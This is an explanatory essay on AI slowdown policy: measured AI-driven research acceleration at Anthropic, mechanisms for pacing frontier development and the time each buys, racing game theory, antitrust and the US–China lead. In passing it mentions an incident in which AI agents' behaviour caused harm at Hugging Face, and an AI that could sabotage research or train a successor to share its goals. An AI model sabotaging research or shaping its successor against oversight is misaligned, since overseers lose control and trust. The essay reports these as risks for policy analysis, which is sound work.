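Whether an incident like this one should count depends on whether the rule is based on damage or behaviour. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds. Someone could have argued that the agents' behaviour made much greater harm imminent, but a judge might well have disagreed.

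### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on the other trigger that Amodei cites comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

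Part of the estimate rests on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. METR also relied on interviews and confidential data, and its team was not unanimous. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on open-ended work.

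**Is AI the cause?** A company's models can improve faster for other reasons. When Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have caught up after lagging behind, or made a jump in training compute that it could not keep repeating. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it could not rule out that Anthropic had been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. METR subjectively estimated AI's share of the present acceleration at roughly 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

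**Why do staff report so much more?** In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, employees doing some of their work 12 times faster does not mean the company improves its models 12 times faster. If a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments to run, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

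Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its *When AI builds itself* concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds sceptically to a claim of a fourfold gain, arguing that AI is very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

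**Why were Anthropic's published figures lower?** Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the gain from AI as large but less than a doubling. A private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later document, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR got a higher figure than that partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

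The August figure also measures something different from METR's. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's earlier pace, whatever caused the change. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Anthropic's statement and METR's could then both be roughly true, though the earlier pace already included some help from AI. METR nevertheless concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

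Whether AI progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement takes the same amount of work as the last, it arrives in half the time, and the one after that in a quarter. But if each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though research is faster. A doubling so far is compatible with either outcome. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR published a note in July on a paper that models this feedback.

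METR saw no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it learned more. Its interviews suggested that AI was still mostly assisting researchers, with early signs of more autonomous work. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the acceleration will continue, which METR could not establish.

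This trigger comes late even if the measurements are good. METR published evidence in November 2026 of a change that it dates to about October 2025. Anthropic moved at twice its old pace over those roughly 13 months, making progress that would previously have taken more than two years. People outside the company had little chance of seeing the change sooner, because some of the best evidence came from three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

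### Who declares that a trigger has fired?

At present, a company usually decides for itself when to slow down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a comment thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, but her assessment does not bind the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is in charge of the policy, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy.

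Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, since helping others speed up would work against a slowdown. But without those details, the public cannot verify this trigger directly and has to rely on assessors who see the confidential data. METR takes no payment for its work, and its team now has employee-like access at Anthropic, but it cannot order a slowdown.

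According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei proposes that a public authority should be able to stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities, and to extend the waiting period for a new model. This would take the decision away from companies with a commercial reason to continue, but officials may have their own reasons to act or not to act. Under the risk limit that Lifland and colleagues prefer, several independent assessors would estimate the danger at each company, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press the assessors for favourable answers, and warn that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

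Another of their proposals, which mostly avoids the need for a declaration, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow research a great deal if AI were improving very fast, because the older models would be far behind the newest ones. If AI were improving slowly, a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one and the rule would have little effect. People who doubt that AI will soon build its own successors could therefore accept the rule without first agreeing that the danger is real. An auditor would still have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research.

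## How much time does each kind of slowdown buy?

If a company delays one activity by six weeks, it usually delays dangerous capabilities by less than that, because the rest of its work continues. To compare slowdowns, one has to estimate how much each delays a given capability relative to development at full speed.

The AI Futures Project has used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how long several kinds of slowdown would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the estimated delays for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which equals the best people at AI research and can automate it completely. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

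These estimates come from one group's model, and each is the median of a wide range of results. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so low estimates for his measures support its argument.

### A full stop

The simplest option that Lifland and colleagues describe forbids companies to improve frontier models, including those only their own staff use. A government could make this easy to enforce by requiring each company to use all its compute to run models for customers. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy.

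Taken literally, though, the rule would leave companies no compute for their own safety experiments, which is a serious drawback if the point of stopping is safety research. The government could exempt those experiments, but then it would have to check that they were safety research, and the rule would be much less simple.

A full stop delays new capabilities by roughly as long as it lasts, minus whatever the company quickly makes up afterwards.

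### Delaying a pretraining run

Postponing one pretraining run leaves almost all other work unaffected. Researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models through reinforcement learning and use those models to write code. Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement, like the one Anthropic announced in November, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

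Part of the explanation is probably that the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's R&D compute, according to the blogger felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. Most of the rest goes to looking for better methods. If the run starts six weeks late, researchers can use the chips reserved for it to run experiments, and the run can use any methods found in the meantime. The new model may still reach customers six weeks late, so the delay can do the company real commercial harm while slowing automated research very little.

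### Capping the compute for capabilities R&D

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move compute from capabilities R&D to customers and safety work, and publish audited figures for how they use it. They illustrate the change with an example budget:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 1% |
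| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds back into training counts towards the cap, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. The cap also covers experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself and the internal use of AI for any of these. Work that makes models more capable counts even if it also makes them safer. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline.

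They estimate that a 15% cap, slightly tighter than the one in the example, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI. They call the estimate rough, say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

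Research slows down by less than the cut in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments side by side helps less and less. The cut in the example, from 66% to 20%, is about as large as that gap, so by Parrack's ratio research would continue at roughly half its former speed. ChinaTalk argues that capabilities also fall back less than one might expect when a company gives up a large share of its compute, since each step up takes several times as much compute as the last.

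A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If a company growing at that rate cut capabilities R&D from 66% to 15% of its compute, the amount of compute it used for capabilities would return to its previous level in just under two years. To maintain the slowdown, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the growth in compute directly.

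*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If time horizons had been doubling every four months, they would then double every eight, and a 16-fold increase would take 32 months instead of 16. This result assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute. The paper notes that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

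Lifland and colleagues would set minimum shares for uses other than capabilities R&D, instead of capping it directly. For example, reserving at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research would leave at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety projects, so it would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities work where rivals could read it. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a safety project was secretly improving capabilities. The government would measure how capable models were becoming and adjust the minimums accordingly.

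Customers might get more service under a cap, although they would wait longer for better models. The think tank IFP argues that moving resources from risky automated research to applications and safety need not slow innovation overall, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Parrack adds that a steadier pace could save time by preventing accidents and failed training runs. That is plausible for a company such as OpenAI, which lost weeks to forced pauses in 2026. But careful development is probably not always faster, because companies still need a lot of persuading to do it.

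Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) he objects that they seem "fairly easy to game". A company could label capabilities work as safety research or as serving customers. Larsen and Dean's broad definition is meant to prevent this, but it would also count some genuine safety research against the cap.

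### Waiting periods and older models

Amodei proposes a 60- to 90-day waiting period during which a company could still sell its new model. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety work, so its researchers can study a new model during the wait.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027, would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimated delays for a 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks respectively, provided the company follows the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland thinks the shorter wait is also useful as practice.

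A simple example with invented numbers shows why the later milestone moves further. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once the company can use it. The company then finishes its models in these months:

| Model | No waiting period | Three months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
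| Third | 21 | 24 | 28.5 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 27 | 33 |

With a three-month wait, the second model is six weeks late and the fourth is four and a half months late. The delays add up because the company starts work on each model with weaker AI help than it would otherwise have had. If each new model sped up research by only 10%, the same wait would delay the second model by about eight days.

The nine-month column shows the effect of Lifland and colleagues' rule, which sets a minimum age for models used for AI research. The rule also delays when an AI capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its goals, gets the opportunity to do so.

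The easiest way to avoid a waiting period is to improve models in small steps. Amodei's version applies only to significantly more capable models, so a company might release a series of modest updates and use each one immediately. Lifland's estimates assume that every incremental improvement is subject to the waiting period, which he calls a generous assumption. The exemption for safety work creates another loophole, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

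Even on that generous assumption, Amodei's proposed law would gain only a few months. He has said an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so under this model he would need a much longer wait or another restriction to get the time he wants. Lifland thinks even two years would be too little. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an international agreement.

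### How much depends on an intelligence explosion

The estimates for waiting periods depend heavily on how far AI will speed up its own development. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that each improvement will speed up research by less than the one before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at simple addition to producing major results.

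If Naam is right, a waiting period would slow progress only a little, but researchers would also lose little, because they can manage without the newest model. If Patel is right, a waiting period could slow progress much more. A compute cap would slow progress in either case, since human researchers also need compute for their experiments. But if Patel is right, the cap could slow it less than expected, because AI systems doing research might find ways to make progress with very few experiments. This is a reason to use both measures, at least until it is clearer how much AI is contributing to research.

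### Compute overhang

During a pause on training, chipmakers can still make better chips and researchers can still find better algorithms. When the pause ends, the same money buys a larger training run, and each unit of compute achieves more. This store of unused compute and ideas is called compute overhang, and it can make progress jump when companies resume training.

The jump in progress after a pause can cancel much of the delay. Suppose a company stops training for six months, then makes up four months of the missed progress soon after it resumes. The lasting delay is two months. It would be zero only if everything needed for the missed progress had built up during the pause and the company could use it at once.

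A pause can even leave researchers less time when they need it most. felipecalerof calls the best period for preparation a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability to be worth studying but do not yet have it. Suppose the window would run from month 12 to month 24 without a pause. If a company pauses for six months first and catches up only after entering the window, it might enter in month 18 and leave in month 26. The dangerous capability arrives two months later, but researchers have eight months in the window instead of 12. felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts until it ends, such as a gradually rising ceiling on training compute.

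Several things limit the jump. If the pause also covers experiments, researchers discover fewer new methods to save up. A large training run still takes time. Companies also need time to build any data centres they didn't build during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it. This last limit disappears if companies keep building during the pause because they expect it to end.

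AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives another reason to doubt a full catch-up. Impressive new systems attract researchers, who then speed up progress, and a pause means fewer such systems. It also compares two years of steady progress with a two-year pause followed by a jump of the same size. The pause might be just as useful for passing laws or securing laboratories, but steady progress is clearly better for studying how more capable models behave, because those models do not exist during the pause.

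A long slowdown has a different problem, which is that the forbidden level becomes cheaper to reach as chips and algorithms improve. More companies and countries can then reach it, and anyone who breaks the rules can jump further ahead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that inspectors who needed several days to detect a violation might be too late, because the intelligence explosion could already be over. Raising the ceiling slowly reduces some of this risk. felipecalerof would also tax R&D compute below the ceiling, and notes that companies become willing to pay more over time, which reduces the risk further but makes the tax less effective at slowing development.

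### Resuming in a worse position

Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it in a worse position. Every temporary pause ends, so its supporters have to show that conditions will be better when it does. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply to an earlier essay of his, he thought a pause would put several present advantages at risk, including a small compute overhang, competition among several developers instead of dominance by one, and liberal democracies' control of the chip supply chain.

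The reply to Leicht's objection is that it treats a pause like drawing a new future at random from all the ways AI might develop. A six-month pause would hardly change who controls the chip supply chain, though it could noticeably increase the overhang. A longer pause could change more of these advantages, so Leicht's objection matters more to people who want to stop for years.

Leicht does support preparing to slow down. He would combine limits on compute, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Otherwise, he expects frightened politicians to use blunt measures, such as closing a laboratory or ordering companies to spend all their compute on customers, which would amount to a full stop in AI development.

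### The mechanisms compared

The figures in this table are the AI Futures Project's estimates. The entries for a full stop and the nine-month rule follow from how those restrictions work, not from the project's model.

| Mechanism | Delay | Main cost | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop to improving frontier models | At most about the length of the stop | No better models, and perhaps less safety research | Save up chips and ideas, then catch up |
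| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | One model reaches customers late | Continue experiments and improve existing models |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities R&D from January 2027 | About a year | Better models arrive later | Label capabilities work as something else |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Researchers briefly work with an older model | Improve models in small steps, or call the work safety research |
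| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones | Researchers work with older models for longer | The same |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | Longer than with a 90-day wait | Research falls well behind what the newest models would allow | Dispute which uses count as AI research |

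## Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

A developer or country that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Whether it should slow down anyway depends partly on how those rivals respond.

### The racing game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between two states, but the model works just as well for two companies. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

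Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in this example, losing is worth 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides equally. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner slowed down, there is no such risk. Suppose also that a company racing against one that slows down wins nine times in ten (an invented figure). The table gives A's average payoff.

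| | Catastrophe is as bad as winning is good | Catastrophe is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B slows down | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| A slows down, B races | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |

In the middle column, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would each get 0.50 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

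In the right-hand column, A would slow down if it were sure B would too, because 0.50 is better than 0.23. If A expects B to race, A should race as well. A should slow down if it thinks B is at least about 50% likely to slow down, so assurances about B's plans can change what A does.

With these numbers, A races whatever B does if a catastrophe is less than about twice as bad as winning is good. A would slow down even if B were certain to race only if a catastrophe were at least about 22 times as bad. If the loser still gets half of what the winner gets, those thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 10. A company that trusts its rival to use superintelligence reasonably well therefore has much less reason to race.

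Other models are less favorable to slowing down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not discourage racing, because a player that waits suffers just as much if the other's AI goes wrong. The answer depends on whether one side's restraint lowers the overall risk. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, it does, because the cautious side may still win. That is plausible for a developer with a clear lead, but less so for one of several closely matched developers.

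### Why more rivals and more information can add danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let any number of teams compete. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The model includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability varies over the same range as safety:

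| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These illustrate the main result and are not forecasts. More teams and more enmity between them usually make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does information, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing settles for an average level of caution.

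That finding concerns how capable the rivals are, not whether they have slowed down. In the trust problem, knowing that a rival has slowed down is what lets a company slow down too. Outside assessors might therefore do the most good by publishing whether a company is keeping to its limits, but not how strong its unreleased models are.

### "We will slow down if the others do"

A company that doesn't trust its rivals to slow down can make a conditional pledge to slow down once they have. But if two companies both make this pledge, they can keep their word without ever slowing down. Adding companies makes the condition harder to meet. If there are five developers and each rival is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four rivals of a given company do so is only 66%. Companies can also disagree about whether the condition has been met, since a rival may announce that it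 is delaying a pretraining run by six weeks even though this hardly slows its research.

Some conditions instead let a developer loosen its safeguards in response to a rival. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's careless release could then lead others to lower their standards.

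A pledge to pause also becomes harder to carry out the longer a developer waits. Rodriguez estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor had AI that could do all of its research, a month's pause might put that competitor several months ahead.

A pledge is more likely to work if it names the companies, sets a shared start date, and has an outsider confirm that they have all started. Detecting cheating quickly also helps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about agreements between states, puts the first defector's chance of winning the resulting race near 50% if others notice quickly, but says it could be much higher if the defector builds up a lead first.

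Amodei relies partly on imitation rather than conditions. He says other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and cite that practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic. This is his account of his own company. It is believable for practices that require little of a developer, such as publishing a risk report. But a slowdown gives up part of the lead, so rivals have a good reason not to copy it.

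### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, companies that want a firm agreement face a legal obstacle in Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts condemn a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

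The law firm thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. Companies would be safer if they funded safety research jointly while each set its own timetable, but then they would not have agreed to slow down. Arguing that the agreement is meant to protect the public may not help much, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

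Within hours of Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed versions of it, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted a waiver was wise because it might strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want structured safety talks instead.

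A waiver would make an agreement to slow down legal, but it wouldn't force companies to keep it. That may be enough if each company wants to slow down and only needs to know that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to punish violations. A law that applies to every American frontier developer would remove the need for a waiver and could be enforced. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling this the most effective method. The article objects, as other critics do, that such rules would shut out new competitors. Applying the rules only above a very large amount of compute would address much of that objection. But no American law or waiver would bind developers in China.

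### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article, reported in late November that the gap might grow to as many as nine months, up from between three and six.

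Opponents of a slowdown think this lead is too small to give any of it up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying "every month counts". If whoever builds superintelligence first gains a permanent military advantage, losing the lead once could be irreversible.

But part of China's progress depends on America's. One way Chinese developers can benefit from American models is distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the experiment confirms that distillation works but doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from American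 models. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, because followers also benefit from proven techniques, cheaper training data and stolen secrets.

According to an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate reported by ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch measured, but the evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole saves China slightly more time than that, and that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

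Imitating the leader helps a rival catch up but not overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would make it hard to truly surpass.

### Why the compute ratios differ

IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 compares the compute of groups of leading American and Chinese laboratories, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, gets 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole and 3.5 to 1 for one leading laboratory in each. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the national ratio at 10 to 1, while the American and Chinese shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), 77% and 12%, imply about 6 to 1.

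Who builds a given model first depends more on the compute available to one developer than on national totals, which matter most for how many AI workers a country can deploy. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the estimated lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13-month estimate works out to just over three months per doubling. At that rate, a 3.5-fold advantage would be worth about six months, which is less than the average gap that already exists despite copying. Either the best comparison would show an advantage larger than 3.5-fold, or compute explains less of the American lead than IFP thinks.

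### What happens if the US slows down alone?

In the first of two scenarios ChinaTalk considers, the United States restricts what developers can put into AI research, such as compute or help from AI. ChinaTalk expects this to use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures allow a rough check. Cutting capabilities R&D from 66% to 20% of compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, gives up a little under two doublings of compute, or about five and a half months. The lead from compute would fall from 13 months to about seven and a half. If copying still recovered half of the lead, China would end up nearly four months behind. If copying still recovered 6.5 months, China would be only one month behind. The conclusion still holds, but only narrowly in the second case.

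In the second scenario, companies keep developing models but delay their release for safety tests. If drafting gives China about six months and American companies hold back each model for another six, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. American companies would lose some sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. This scenario does not slow the development of capabilities inside American laboratories, and it protects the lead only if spies cannot access the unreleased models.

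Parrack assumes that a slowdown would improve safety and asks whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. He concludes that it could, because its main advantage is compute rather than its models' lead of a few months. Extra compute speeds up research, so American developers could give up some of their lead to work on safety and security and still match China's pace with a fraction of their compute. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

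### Where the optimistic conclusion could fail

**Export controls may fail.** The compute advantage depends on keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting these chips to Chinese companies before the US Commerce Department tightened its rules. The Chinese developer Zhipu then reportedly postponed releases, which suggests that the controls had been leaking and that tightening them had an effect. Chinese chips are also improving, although Epoch AI finds that Huawei's network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Leaks and better Chinese chips can probably remove only part of the advantage over a few months, but they could remove much more over several years.

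**China may pool its compute.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. Leading American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and the paper judged that China could match that, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and five American companies share those equally. If China put half its compute into one research project, an American company would need 28% of its own to match it. Under a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, the Chinese project would have nearly twice as much research compute as any one American company. A unilateral cap may therefore have to be looser than 15%, or American developers may have to pool some of their work. But a project on that scale would take chips away from China's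 other companies and customers.

**Spies may steal the weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without training it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or research secrets overnight, and laboratories are not on course to withstand a determined state. This is more a reason not to rely on a lead than a reason not to slow down, because a fast developer can lose its weights too. A slowdown helps if companies use it to improve security, but otherwise they give up time and can still have the model stolen.

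Anthropic's early estimate is that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences succeed, they would lengthen the American lead. They would also weaken the argument that China slows down when America does, because China would copy less and its progress would depend less on what American companies release.

**The lead may be too short.** Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for alignment work, which is longer than a lead of seven to nine months. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead, and he wants export controls and action against distillation to widen that lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is far longer than any lead America is likely to have.

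In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. A country that promises to slow down once its lead is comfortable is making a conditional pledge too, and unless it specifies how large that lead must be, the condition may never be met.

### When slowing down alone is still justified

A company or country that is ahead can slow down at less risk of losing than one that is level with its rival. In the racing game, a leader that would win 90% of the time if both sides raced or both slowed down wins 50% of the time if it slows down alone. If losing is again worth nothing, slowing down alone is worthwhile for this leader when a catastrophe is at least 3.5 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 22 times for two equal rivals. A leader that would otherwise win 99% of the time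 still wins 92% of the time if it slows down alone.

Widening the lead does not persuade the laggard to stop. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, criticizes Amodei's reliance on export controls for this reason. This holds in the model, where the laggard stops only if it fears a catastrophe enough. But when the lead is very large, the laggard's racing does less harm because it is so unlikely to win.

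The break-even inequality can also include the risk of losing the lead. Suppose a one-year slowdown reduces the value of a good outcome by 0.75%, China would otherwise have no chance of winning, and a Chinese victory would halve the remaining value. If the slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, it is worthwhile only if it gives China less than about a 3% chance of winning. If it lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, it is worthwhile as long as China's chance stays below about 32%. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they differ on how dangerous AI is.

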